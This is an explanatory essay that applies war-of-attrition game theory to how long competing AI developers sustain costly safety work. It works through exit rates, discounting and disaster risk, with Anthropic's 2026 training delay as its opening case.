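# How long rival AI developers keep up costly safety work: models of attrition and exit

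## What is being sustained, what is being won, and what counts as giving up

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for an enormous market while spending money to make those systems safer, and some of that spending earns back less than it costs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to study how long such spending can last before one company gives it up. Its main model for this is the war of attrition, a game in which each player spends resources to stay in and gains if the other leaves first.

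A recent case includes most of these elements. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, postponed pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks and no safety incident prompted it. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving model capabilities to working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects are continuing, which will recover part of the lost time.

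A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how far a future system might surpass human intelligence. Making a proposal requires little sacrifice, but both companies had by then pledged to slow development. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that these pledges were unsettling some of the companies' startup customers.

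AI developers are competing for a large market. Anthropic's expected value alone was above $1 trillion when it filed to sell shares to the public in October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. About a month later, it delayed a model on its own for six weeks while continuing its research. A delay that limited may be something one company will accept alone. In the essay announcing it, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that only a law would make everyone comply.

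Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, against commitments of roughly $800 billion to buy computing power. If a developer with that much cash gave up safety work, it would most likely do so by choice, well before bankruptcy forced it to, so a theory of choice is more useful here than a theory of insolvency.

### Safety work, running cost and prize

Safety work means testing, safeguards, research or delay that a developer undertakes at its own expense and that lowers the risk from its systems. Anthropic's postponement of a training run and its reassignment of engineers both count. Some measures are harder to classify. UA.News also reported that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Measures like these protect both the public from a stolen model and Anthropic's own property.

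The running cost, *c*, is what safety work costs per year, minus any revenue it brings in. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on testing and safeguards, and the work brings in $200 million from customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Then *c* is $300 million. If the same work brought in $600 million, *c* would be negative, and profit alone would explain why the developer keeps it up.

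Delay also costs money, because the next model starts earning later while the bills continue. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on usage, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the risks in the company's filing. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, in which case it would bear such costs while others did not.

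The prize is much smaller than the whole market, because a developer that drops safety work stays in business and may do well. Let *V*, the survivor's value, be what the future is worth to a developer still doing safety work when its rival stops. Let *W*, the dropper's value, be what the future is worth to the developer that stops first. The prize is *V* − *W*. If *V* is $50 billion and *W* is $45 billion, the prize is $5 billion. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), by John Maynard Smith, the British biologist who devised the game, makes the same point with two birds contesting a territory too small for both. The loser nests somewhere worse, so the prize is the difference in breeding success between the two places.

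*V* does not clearly exceed *W* for AI developers. The last company with serious safeguards might win over cautious customers, recruits and regulators. It might also fall behind a rival that has shed the cost of safeguards and sped up. In that case *W* is larger, and each developer would want to give up first.

### Four meanings of exit

In the literature on wars of attrition, players exit, concede or surrender. When the players are AI developers, those words can refer to four different acts.

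**Dropping**, the main sense of exit here, means giving up costly safety work while staying in the market. As long as both developers hold out, both keep their safeguards, so a long holdout is good for safety.

**Stopping** means ceasing to develop more capable systems. Suppose two developers both think the race is dangerous, and each hopes the other will quit first. A long holdout is then bad for safety, because holding out means continuing to race. Anthropic's delay is safety work rather than stopping, because the company intends to resume training. Cutting the delay short to keep up with OpenAI would be dropping.

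**Market exit** means leaving the industry altogether, and most of the economic theory concerns it. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) asked which firm leaves first when demand shrinks and the industry has too much capacity. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) studied two firms that each know their own costs but have to guess the other's. How such a long holdout affects safety depends on which company remains and how it behaves.

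**Volunteering** means giving in by taking on the burden of providing something that a rival also wants. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) models the private supply of public goods this way. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) uses more everyday examples, such as a crying baby who keeps everyone awake until someone gets up. Among AI developers, the equivalent might be an expensive testing method that every company could use once one of them built it. A long holdout is bad for safety because all of them go without the method while they wait.

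A finding that contests last a long time can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what the players were holding out for. This needs to be checked before findings from the study of public goods or shrinking industries are applied to AI developers.

### The vocabulary of the game

A small example illustrates most of the terms. Two developers compete for a prize of $10 million, and each month of holding out costs each of them $1 million. The contest ends when one of them drops out.

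An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose developer A plans never to drop and developer B plans to drop at once. B cannot do better, because waiting costs money and A will never leave. A cannot do better either, because it collects $10 million at no cost. This pair of plans is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which A drops at once and B never drops. Levin's lecture notes, *Wars of Attrition* (2004), start from equilibria of this lopsided kind. Now suppose that both plan to drop after exactly three months. This pair is not an equilibrium, because either developer could wait a moment longer and take the whole prize.

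A plan that names a fixed date is a pure strategy. A **mixed strategy** leaves the date to chance. Suppose each developer rolls a ten-sided die every month and drops when it shows a one. Against such a rival, waiting another month costs $1 million and brings a one-in-ten chance of $10 million, which is worth $1 million on average. Waiting and dropping are therefore equally good, so neither developer can gain by abandoning the die, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. The die represents whatever makes the date unpredictable to a rival, such as a funding round that goes badly or a private argument among executives.

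The **exit rate**, written *h* and usually stated per year, is the chance that a developer drops in a given period if nobody has dropped yet. Levin also calls it the hazard rate, the term statisticians use. For the die it is 10% a month, however long the contest has run. The chance of dropping in one particular month, judged from the start, is different because the developer must first reach that month. To drop in the twelfth month, a developer must get through eleven rolls and then roll a one, which has about a 3% chance of happening. If the rival never drops, the developer has a 28% chance of still holding out after a year.

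**Discounting** means counting later money for less than money now. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly rate at which a developer marks down future payoffs, and the **present value** of a future sum is what it is worth today after the markdown. At a rate of 10%, $110 million due in a year has a present value of $100 million, and $100 million due in ten years has a present value of about $39 million. A yearly flow that never ends is worth the flow divided by the rate, so $10 million a year is worth $100 million today at 10% and $200 million at 5%. Bilodeau and Slivinski use this calculation to rule out people who would never volunteer because the job costs them more than the present value of the improvement it brings. In the contest over safety work, a developer pays the running cost now for a prize that may come years later, so the discount rate directly affects whether waiting seems worthwhile.

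### From animal displays to price wars

Maynard Smith came to the game by asking why animals of the same species usually fight without causing serious injury. Biologists often explained this restraint as being for the good of the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulation to show that restraint benefits the individual as well. The 1974 paper then analyzed contests without real fighting, which Maynard Smith called displays. Two animals posture at each other, both spend time and energy, and the one that continues longer wins. The winner spends no more time and energy than the loser, because the contest ends when the loser leaves.

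He looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once the whole population has adopted it. Persisting for a fixed time is not stable. If every animal persists up to a cost of 3 for a prize of 10, a mutant that persists slightly longer beats them all. Raising the fixed time does not help, because once persisting costs more than half the prize, the animals have a net loss on average, and one that leaves at once does better. The stable strategy is to persist for a random time drawn from a negative exponential distribution, as a constant exit rate produces. The average gain from playing is then zero.

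In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Game theory*, Maynard Smith described two people competing for a ten-dollar prize who on average spend as much on the contest as the prize is worth. He was fairly sure the mathematics was right but thought the outcome absurd, since sensible people would toss a coin. Animals can settle a contest in a similar way by using a difference that both can see, even an irrelevant one. The 1974 paper cites an experiment by the zoologist Hans Kummer with hamadryas baboons. A male who had watched another male pair with a female for fifteen minutes left her to him, and when Kummer reversed the roles with a second female, the other male gave way.

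A convention that marks one side as the loser in advance saves animals wasted effort. Between two developers holding out over safety work, it would do harm, because the marked loser would drop that work on the first day.

The paper also considers whether a contestant should announce how long it intends to last, and Maynard Smith concluded that it should not. If animals retreated before a stronger announcement, every animal would announce that it would go on forever, and the announcements would carry no information. A developer's public promise to keep up its safety work may also carry no information, unless the developer would lose something by breaking it.

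Economists took up the game in the 1980s. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, credit Maynard Smith with introducing it. In its general form, each of two players chooses a time at which to concede. A player's payoff from conceding falls over time, but at any moment a player does better if the other concedes first. A price war is one example. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, describes two ride-sharing companies that cut fares to drive each other out, both expecting to lose money while the price war lasts. Decamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti add labour strikes, delayed agreements on economic stabilisation and competition between technological standards.

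Gieczewski points out that the classic war of attrition has equilibria in which one player or the other surrenders immediately, and another in which either may win after a fight of random length. Predicting a holding time, the time until the first developer gives up, therefore requires a reason to expect one equilibrium over the others, as well as knowledge of the running cost and the prize.

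## The basic contest between two developers with a running cost

The simplest version of the contest has two identical developers, A and B. Each has a running cost *c* of $1 billion a year. The survivor's value *V* is $10 billion, and the dropper's value *W* is zero. Both developers know these figures. Neither discounts the future, and neither can run out of money.

At every moment each developer chooses whether to continue or drop out, and the contest ends when one drops out. The survivor collects $10 billion, the other collects nothing, and neither recovers what it has spent. *V* is net of anything the survivor later spends on safety work.

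*Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information*, a set of online notes, describes the war of attrition as an auction in which both bidders pay the lower bid. A bid is the longest time a developer is willing to hold out. If A is willing to hold out for twelve years and B for three, both spend $3 billion before B quits, and A comes out $7 billion ahead.

Sharing the prize would avoid the contest, but some prizes lose most of their value when shared. In *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, Geritz (2011) gives the example of an animal that does better to leave a territory than to share it, because half of it supports fewer offspring than a whole territory in a poorer habitat. Two developers would have similar trouble sharing a reputation as the only careful company in the industry.

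The rules also assume that each developer notices at once when the other stops its safety work. In practice, a company could quietly cut its testing, and its rival would keep paying for safety work to outlast a competitor that had already given up.

### The exit rate at which waiting breaks even

Suppose A is deciding whether to drop today or hold out for one more day. The extra day costs about $2.7 million. In return, B may drop during the day, in which case A collects $10 billion. If B's exit rate is *h* per year, the chance that B drops in a short stretch of time *dt* is *h·dt*, so waiting brings an average gain of *h·dt·V*. It costs *c·dt*. A is indifferent between waiting and dropping when the two are equal:

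*c·dt = h·dt·V*, and therefore *h = c/V*.

With *c* = 1 and *V* = 10, the exit rate is 0.1 a year, so B's chance of exiting on any given day is about one in 3,650. That chance of gaining $10 billion is worth about $2.7 million, which equals the cost of staying in for the day.

No other constant rate would keep the contest going. If B's exit rate were 0.2, waiting would bring A an average of $2 billion a year for a cost of $1 billion, so A would never drop. B would then do best to drop at once, since its rival never will. If B's exit rate were 0.05, waiting would bring A an average of only $500 million a year, and A would drop at once. A is indifferent between waiting and dropping only when the rate is exactly 0.1, and it must be indifferent for its date of dropping to be uncertain. The same reasoning applied to B gives A's exit rate.

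Doubling the running cost doubles the exit rate to 0.2 a year. Doubling the prize halves it to 0.05, because waiting for a larger prize would more than break even unless the rival were less likely to leave. Doubling both leaves the rate at 0.1 because, as Levin notes, only the ratio of benefit to cost matters.

### How long the contest lasts

Either developer can end the contest, so the two exit rates add up to 0.2 a year. The mean holding time is one divided by this sum, 1/(2*h*), which is 5 years. In terms of the cost and the prize, it is *V*/(2*c*).

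Each developer would last ten years on average against a rival that never gave up. The contest is shorter because it ends when the less persistent developer gives up. Parker and Thompson (1980) faced a related problem in *Dung Fly Struggles* when they tested the theory on fighting insects. They could not observe each fly's limit, because the fly with the lower limit ends the fight, so they had to work out what distribution of contest lengths the theory implied. Researchers studying AI companies have the same difficulty. They can learn from the record when the first company dropped its safety work, but not how much longer the other would have continued.

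The chance that both developers are still doing the safety work after *t* years is *e* to the power −2*ht*. This gives 82% after one year, 50% after about three and a half years, 37% after five and 14% after ten. The average contest lasts five years, well above the median, because a few very long contests raise the average. About one in twenty lasts more than fifteen years.

Because the exit rate is constant, the time already served does not affect the time remaining. Two developers that have held out for four years can expect to hold out for another five on average, just as they could at the start. The $4 billion each has spent cannot be recovered, and each further day costs the same and carries the same chance that the rival will quit. In this version of the game, a long record of keeping up safety work therefore makes exit neither more nor less likely, although it can be informative when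 rivals do not know each other's costs or prizes.

### Where the value of the prize goes

A developer that drops at once earns zero. In the equilibrium just described, a developer is indifferent between dropping at once and dropping at any later date, so every later date must also earn zero on average. Average winnings do equal average costs. Each developer wins the $10 billion prize half the time, which is worth $5 billion on average, and pays $1 billion a year for an average of five years, which also comes to $5 billion. Together the two spend $10 billion on average, the full value of the prize.

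Outcomes vary widely between contests. If one developer drops after a year, the winner is $9 billion ahead and the loser has lost $1 billion. If the contest lasts twelve years, the winner has lost $2 billion and the loser $12 billion. In the 14% of contests that last more than ten years, even the winner would have done better to drop on the first day. Neither developer made a mistake, since the expected gain from continuing equaled the cost each day.

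Economists call this kind of loss rent dissipation, the subject of Fudenberg and Tirole's *Understanding Rent Dissipation* (1987). A "rent" here is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, and firms dissipate it when they spend it competing for it.

On average, fighting uses up only the prize, which is the difference between the values of winning and losing, as with Maynard Smith's two birds. If *V* were $50 billion and *W* $40 billion, fighting would use up an average of $10 billion between the two developers. Each would be left with an average of $40 billion, the same amount it would have had by dropping on the first day.

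The spending is a loss to the developers, but it pays for an average of five years of safety work at two companies. Levin describes the equilibria in which one player leaves immediately as efficient, because nobody wastes resources on fighting. In this contest, such an equilibrium would mean one company gave up its safety work on the first day. The developers' joint interest in a short contest therefore conflicts with the public's interest in a long one.

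### The general conditions

The example above is a special case of the model in Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson's *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, where the running cost can change over time and the two players can have different payoffs. *L*(*t*) is what a player gets by conceding first at time *t*, and *F*(*t*) is what it gets if the other player concedes first at that time. *L* stands for "leader", the player who concedes first and loses, and *F* stands for "follower". In the example, *L*(*t*) is −*t* and *F*(*t*) is 10 − *t*.

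A war of attrition has to meet two main conditions:

- Outlasting the rival beats leaving first. At any time after the start, *F* is greater than *L*. It must also be better to outlast the rival than to concede at the same instant.
- The value of leaving first falls with time. *L* declines throughout, so a player that is going to lose would rather lose early.

The value of outlasting the rival could rise rather than fall, for example if the market for trustworthy AI were growing quickly.

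Under these conditions, the exit rate that keeps a player indifferent is the speed at which *L* falls divided by the gap between *F* and *L*. In the example, *L* falls by 1 a year and the gap is 10, which gives 0.1 again. The rate is constant because the cost and the prize are constant. If a new generation of models made testing twice as expensive from the third year, each developer's exit rate would double to 0.2 in that year.

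Each developer's choice also depends on what it would gain at the end. Suppose a safety law will take effect in one year, and being ready for it is worth $4 billion to any developer still doing safety work on that day. Continuing the work until then costs $1 billion and brings at least $4 billion, so neither developer stops.

Suppose the law is six years away. Holding out until then costs $6 billion, more than the $4 billion that readiness is worth, so the war of attrition returns. In one equilibrium, each developer has an exit rate of 0.1 a year for the first two years. After that, holding out for the remaining four years costs no more than readiness is worth, and both developers wait for the law. The chance that neither exits in the first two years is 67%. A promise of future regulation can therefore protect safety work well before the regulation arrives, if the developers believe the law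 will arrive on time.

A deadline that brings only losses has the opposite effect. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson mention a study of oil exploration in which a firm that has not drilled by a certain date loses its lease. Every firm would rather drill before the deadline than lose its lease, so a drawn-out contest can be an equilibrium only if someone is certain to drill in time. But the exit rates that keep both firms indifferent always leave some chance that neither drills, so no drawn-out equilibrium exists.

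### Many equilibria from the same cost and prize

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson prove that every game meeting their conditions has at least one equilibrium in which either one player concedes at the start or both wait to the end. Both wait if each prefers the payoff at the end to conceding at the start, as with the law that is one year away. If a player would rather concede at the start than wait to the end, there is an equilibrium in which that player concedes at the start. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson think at least one player has this preference in any interesting application. In the basic contest both do, because holding out forever costs an unlimited amount. The basic contest therefore always has equilibria in which A drops out at once and others in which B does, as well as the drawn-out one.

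Equilibria in which one developer drops its safety work at once still exist when threats must be credible. Suppose both developers expect A to drop at once, but A is still doing safety work a month later. They can treat the delay as a slip and expect A to drop at the next moment, in which case B's best plan is still to wait and A's is still to drop. The plans remain sensible at every later point, so game theorists call these equilibria subgame perfect.

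There is also a whole range of equilibria in between. One developer, say A, may have some chance of dropping at the very start. If it does not drop then, both developers continue with an exit rate of 0.1 a year. Only one of them can have such an opening chance, because if both did, each would gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other had gone. *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information* counts only one drawn-out equilibrium because it rules out any opening chance, but Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson show that a continuous range of opening chances is possible. In the basic contest they give these results:

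| Chance that A drops at the very start | Mean holding time | Chance that nobody has dropped after 5 years | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 years | 37% | $0 |
| 25% | 3.75 years | 28% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 18% | $5 billion |
| 75% | 1.25 years | 9% | $7.5 billion |
| 100% | 0 years | 0% | $10 billion |

In every row, A's average gain is zero and the cost and prize are the same. A forecaster who knew the cost and prize exactly could say only that the mean holding time is between zero and five years, and could not say which developer would stop first. *V*/(2*c*) is better read as an upper limit on the mean holding time than as a forecast of it.

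The same problem affects predictions about policy. If a subsidy halves the running cost and there is no chance that either developer drops out at the start, the mean holding time rises from five years to ten. But suppose the subsidy also leads both developers to expect A to give in early, so that A now has a 60% chance of dropping out at the start. The mean holding time then falls from five years to four, even though safety work has become cheaper. The game allows such a shift in expectations.

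Researchers who want definite comparisons therefore have to choose an equilibrium first. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), which compares conflicts under different states of information, adds a small disturbance to the game and keeps the one equilibrium that remains as the disturbance shrinks to zero. The paper sensibly applies the same rule to every case, but its conclusions then depend on that rule as well as on the costs and prizes.

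For two identical developers, the natural choice is the equilibrium that treats them alike, in which neither has a positive probability of quitting at the start. Maynard Smith's finding that animals can settle a contest by an irrelevant difference is a reason for caution. Once such a difference is visible, choosing at random how long to persist is no longer stable. With a prize of 10, animals that use the difference average 5 each, while those that fight average nothing. AI companies have many visible differences, such as age, size and public image. But such a convention spreads through many repeated contests, and a handful of companies may face this one only once.

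According to the abstract of *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, drawn-out equilibria are most likely to exist when the game has no fixed end or when the players are alike. The basic contest has both features, so it is unusually favourable to a long holdout.

### Why there is no predicted date

Even after an analyst has chosen the drawn-out equilibrium, it gives only a probability distribution of holding times, because a known quitting date would end the contest immediately. Suppose everyone knows that A will stop paying for safety work after exactly three years. B would spend $3 billion to collect $10 billion, so it will not stop before A does. A would therefore spend $3 billion on a contest it is sure to lose, so it stops on the first day instead.

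Setting a later date does not help A. If A's limit is twelve years, B will certainly hold out once two years have passed, because it then has to pay for at most ten more years to win the prize. A cannot expect to win after the second year, so it will not pay to continue beyond it. This makes A's real limit two years, so B holds out from the start and A again drops out on the first day. Levin uses a similar argument to show that no equilibrium has the players fight until a time when one of them is sure to leave. A developer that publicly funds its safety work until a fixed date may therefore encourage its rival to hold out.

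A similar problem arises if B has only some chance of dropping on a particular date. If B had a 20% chance of dropping on 1 January 2030, A would never drop in the last days of December, since staying in would cost a few million dollars more and give it a one-in-five chance of $10 billion. B would then gain nothing by holding out through those days, so it would rather drop before them. In the drawn-out equilibrium, the chance of dropping therefore has to be spread smoothly over time, except for a possible lump of probability at the start.

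### Whether companies can be said to randomise

Boards do not decide at random whether to keep their safety teams. It is also unclear why a company would choose the exact exit rate that leaves its rival indifferent, when it gains nothing from choosing that rate over another.

John Harsanyi, a game theorist, answered both objections in 1973. Real players have small private reasons for preferring one action to another, which their rivals cannot see. Each player then has a definite best choice and makes it deliberately, but the choice looks random to everyone else. Harsanyi proved that in most games with a finite number of actions, the mixed strategies of the simple game closely match this behaviour when the private reasons are small. His proof does not extend to every game played over time, but the idea works for the war of attrition.

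For example, suppose that each developer's prize is equally likely to be any value between $9.9 billion and $10.1 billion, and that only that developer knows the figure. Levin's equations for private prizes imply that a developer in the middle of the range holds out for about seven years. A developer a tenth of the way up the range holds out for about one year, and one nine-tenths of the way up for about 23 years. A rival therefore faces almost the same odds as before, even though neither developer chooses at random.

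This answer also requires great precision. In the example, a difference of less than 1% in the prize more than triples the holding time, and no executive knows the value of outlasting a rival to within 1%. Each developer must also correctly judge its rival's chance of dropping at every date. Among animals, natural selection could produce the right odds over many generations. Maynard Smith pointed out that no individual has to vary its behaviour if the population contains the right mix of animals with different fixed limits. He cited a study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied greatly in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. AI developers are too few, and have had too little practice, for a similar process to have set their exit rates. We should therefore be less confident in the exact shape of the distribution than in the broader conclusion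 that a rival should be unable to predict the exit date.

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, would object to treating the exit rate as a forecast, because he thinks game theory studies the concepts people use to reason about conflict and is not meant to predict behaviour. On that view, the equation *h* = *c*/*V* can still help check a developer's stated reasons. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on safety work and says it does so in the hope of outlasting a rival and winning a prize worth $10 billion. For that to be its reason, it must believe that the rival will drop out at an average rate of at least 10% a year over the time it plans to wait. If its executives privately put the rate at 2%, the company must have another reason for the spending, such as conviction, fear of lawsuits or pressure from staff.

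## How the discount rate changes the holding time

The basic contest left out discounting. Whether a less patient developer gives up sooner, and by how much, depends on how the prize is paid out. Doubling the discount rate can leave the holding time unchanged, halve it, or cut it by more than two-thirds.

### The exit rate with discounting

Suppose again that A is deciding whether to drop now or wait for a short time *dt*. *V* and *W* are present values, measured at the moment when someone drops. Waiting now has two costs. A pays the running cost, *c·dt*, and it also puts off receiving *W*, which costs it the interest on that sum, *rW·dt*. In return, there is a chance *h·dt* that B drops, in which case A gets *V* instead of *W*. A is indifferent between waiting and dropping when

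*h*(*V* − *W*) = *c* + *rW*, and therefore *h* = (*c* + *rW*)/(*V* − *W*).

Suppose *c* is $1 billion a year, *V* is $20 billion, *W* is $10 billion and *r* is 10%. Waiting a year then costs developer A $2 billion, half in running costs and half in lost interest on *W*, the dropper's value. Dividing that by the prize, *V* − *W*, which is $10 billion, gives each developer an exit rate *h* of 0.2 a year. The mean holding time is still 1/(2*h*), which is 2.5 years.

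*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* calculates the exit rate by dividing the speed at which *L* falls by the gap between *F* and *L*, which leads to the same formula. Discounting shrinks the speed and the gap by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the exit rate stays constant. The paper also finds that exponentially shrinking payoffs still allow a range of equilibria, so discounting does not determine which one the developers will play. The holding times below assume there is no chance that either developer drops safety work at the very start, so they are upper limits on the mean.

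Analysts can easily put too much into *W*, which should include only income that begins when the developer drops, such as sales of products that its testing had held up. Most of a large developer's income arrives at the same time whether it holds out or drops, so it should be left out of both *V* and *W*. If the $10 billion in the example came entirely from $1 billion a year that the developer was already earning, the only cost of waiting would be the running cost. The exit rate would then be 0.1, and the mean holding time would be five years instead of 2.5.

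### Four kinds of prize

The next four cases are illustrations, not estimates. In all of them, *c* is $1 billion a year. Discounting is continuous, which gives slightly lower present values than discounting once a year.

The first case is the basic contest, in which the survivor gets $10 billion at once and the dropper gets nothing. With *W* at zero, *r* disappears from the formula and leaves *h* = *c*/*V*, so the mean holding time is five years whether the developers discount at 1% or at 50%. Each day, a developer weighs that day's cost against that day's chance of the prize, and discounting affects both equally.

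Asako (2015), in *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition*, leaves out discounting but remarks that including it would make the war shorter. He studies contests in which only one side can suffer outright defeat, such as a price war between a large firm and a small shop that might lose its credit. The winner takes a single payment and the loser gets nothing. His remark does not follow for the drawn-out equilibrium in which both sides know each other's strength, for the reason just given. It can hold in another version of his model, where the vulnerable side has to fight until a date at which the other side will give up. All of the vulnerable side's costs then come before the prize, so heavier discounting makes fighting less attractive.

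In the second case, the survivor earns $2 billion a year forever once its rival drops out. This income is worth $20 billion at a discount rate of 10% and $10 billion at 20%. The mean holding time is ten years at 10% and five years at 20%.

The third case adds an income of $1 billion a year for the dropper, starting when it drops. Each year of waiting costs a developer $2 billion, because the developer pays the running cost and forgoes the dropper's income. The prize is the difference between the two incomes, $1 billion a year, which is worth $10 billion at 10% and $5 billion at 20%. The holding times fall to 2.5 years at 10% and 1.25 years at 20%, a quarter of those in the second case, because the cost of waiting has doubled and the prize has halved.

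In the fourth case, the dropper again gets nothing, and the survivor's $2 billion a year starts five years after its rival drops. It might take that long for customers to notice which company had kept its safeguards, or for a law rewarding careful developers to pass. The income is worth $12.1 billion at a 10% discount rate but only $3.7 billion at 20%, and the mean holding time falls from about 6.1 years to about 1.8.

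| Prize (billions of dollars) | *V* at 10% | *V* at 20% | Mean holding time at 10% | Mean holding time at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor receives 10 at once | 10 | 10 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Survivor earns 2 a year | 20 | 10 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Survivor earns 2 a year, dropper 1 a year | 20 | 10 | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| Survivor earns 2 a year after a five-year delay | 12.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 years | 1.8 years |

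The fourth case is probably closest to a reputation for safety, which may earn little until an accident or a new law makes customers care about it. If so, the holding time is very sensitive to the discount rate.

Growth in the prize offsets discounting. If the survivor's income in the second case grows by 5% a year, its present value is $2 billion divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value is $40 billion and the mean holding time is 20 years. At 20%, they fall to $13.3 billion and 6.7 years. If the income grew faster than the discount rate forever, the prize would be infinite and nobody would drop. No market grows like that indefinitely, so a few years of very fast growth are a poor guide to *V*.

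### When delay is the only cost

Safety work that pays for itself can still be expensive to continue. Suppose two developers each hold back a product for further testing, and cautious customers pay enough to cover the tests. The running cost *c* is then zero, but every month of waiting postpones the income that either developer would get by dropping the tests and releasing its product. The exit rate in this case is *rW*/(*V* − *W*).

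A footnote in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) describes a contest in which the player who gives in receives a smaller prize and the other player a larger one, and both prizes shrink at a discount rate until then. The players can differ in patience. If they are equally patient and the prizes are $10 billion and $20 billion, each player's exit rate equals the discount rate. The contest then lasts five years on average at a discount rate of 10% and 2.5 years at 20%. At a rate close to zero it would last almost indefinitely, because the prizes would barely shrink while the players waited. Impatience is the only reason to give in here, whereas it has no effect on the holding time when the prize is a lump sum and the players pay a running cost.

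Volunteering can work in the same way. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) allows for many players whose benefits differ and are private. Nobody pays anything while waiting for a volunteer, but if no one ever volunteers, all the players get nothing.

A simpler version has two identical developers who know each other's payoffs. Suppose a new testing method would be worth $300 million to each of them and would cost $100 million to build. The builder nets $200 million and the other developer gets $300 million, so each developer's exit rate is twice the discount rate. The average wait until one of them builds the method is 2.5 years at a 10% discount rate and 1.25 years at 20%. A higher discount rate improves safety in this version because both developers get the method sooner.

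### Disaster risk as extra discounting

Let *λ*, the disaster rate, be the yearly chance of a disaster that ends every developer's payoffs, including the prize, and suppose for now that the developers cannot change it. Waiting then puts *W* at risk as well as delaying it, so the cost of waiting is *c* + (*r* + *λ*)*W* a year. Future income is also worth less, because it arrives only if no disaster happens first. An income that would otherwise be worth its yearly flow divided by *r* is worth that flow divided by *r* + *λ*. A constant disaster rate therefore has the same effect on the exit rate as an equal increase in the discount rate.

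In the second case, a discount rate of 10% and a disaster rate of 10% give each developer an exit rate of 0.1, just as a discount rate of 20% would. If no disaster happens, one of them drops out after five years on average, compared with ten years without the disaster risk. If a disaster also counts as an end to the contest, the contest lasts 3.3 years on average, and one in three ends in disaster while both developers are still doing their safety work.

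Developers who believe AI is very dangerous would give up costly safety work sooner than developers who believe it is safe, as long as they think their own work does not affect the danger. For a lump-sum prize, this effect disappears only if the winner can enjoy the money before any disaster. A payment in company shares would not remove the effect, because the shares would already be worth less if buyers expected a disaster.

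### When dropping makes disaster more likely

Safety work is meant to reduce the danger, so the disaster rate should rise once a developer drops it. Suppose the disaster rate is zero while both developers hold out and 10% a year afterwards, with a discount rate of 10%. In the second case, the mean holding time is again five years, the same as when the disaster rate was 10% throughout. The higher risk makes outlasting the rival less attractive, because the survivor has to live with it, but it does not deter the dropper, which has nothing to lose. In the third case, the dropper has some income to lose, and the mean holding time is 1.7 years, longer than the 1.25 years under a constant 10% risk but shorter than the 2.5 years with no risk.

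The result can be very different when the developers have profitable businesses, because dropping puts their ordinary income at risk and that income no longer cancels out of the calculation. Suppose each developer earns $5 billion a year from its ordinary business and pays the $1 billion running cost out of that, and the survivor would earn an extra $2 billion a year. With a discount rate of 10% and no risk of disaster, the mean holding time is ten years, as in the second case. If a drop by either developer raises the disaster rate from zero to 1% a year, the mean holding time increases to about 17 years.

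A developer that discounts at 10% gains nothing by dropping its safety work if doing so raises the disaster rate from zero to 2.5% a year. Keeping up the work brings in $4 billion a year at no risk, which is worth $40 billion. Dropping it brings in $5 billion a year, discounted at a combined rate of 12.5%, which is also worth $40 billion. If the rise in risk is any larger, neither developer has a reason to drop the work, even if it expects its rival to hold out for ever. At a discount rate of 20%, the rise would have to exceed 5 percentage points to remove that reason, because less patient developers care less about their own future income, which a disaster would take away.

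The deterrent depends on how much each developer believes its own safeguards reduce the risk. A company that thinks they lower the yearly risk by only a tenth of a percentage point would see little danger to its business in dropping them.

### Which discount rate suits an AI developer

Analysts of company decisions usually start from the cost of capital, the return investors require on their money. It is often near 10% for a large listed company, while venture investors commonly want 20% or more from a young one. In the second case, raising the rate from 10% to 20% shortens the holding time from ten years to five. The venture rate partly compensates investors for the many young companies that fail, so adding a separate disaster rate may count some of the same risk twice. But a prize that depends on outlasting a rival is more speculative than most corporate investments, so investors may require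 more than the company's average return to fund it.

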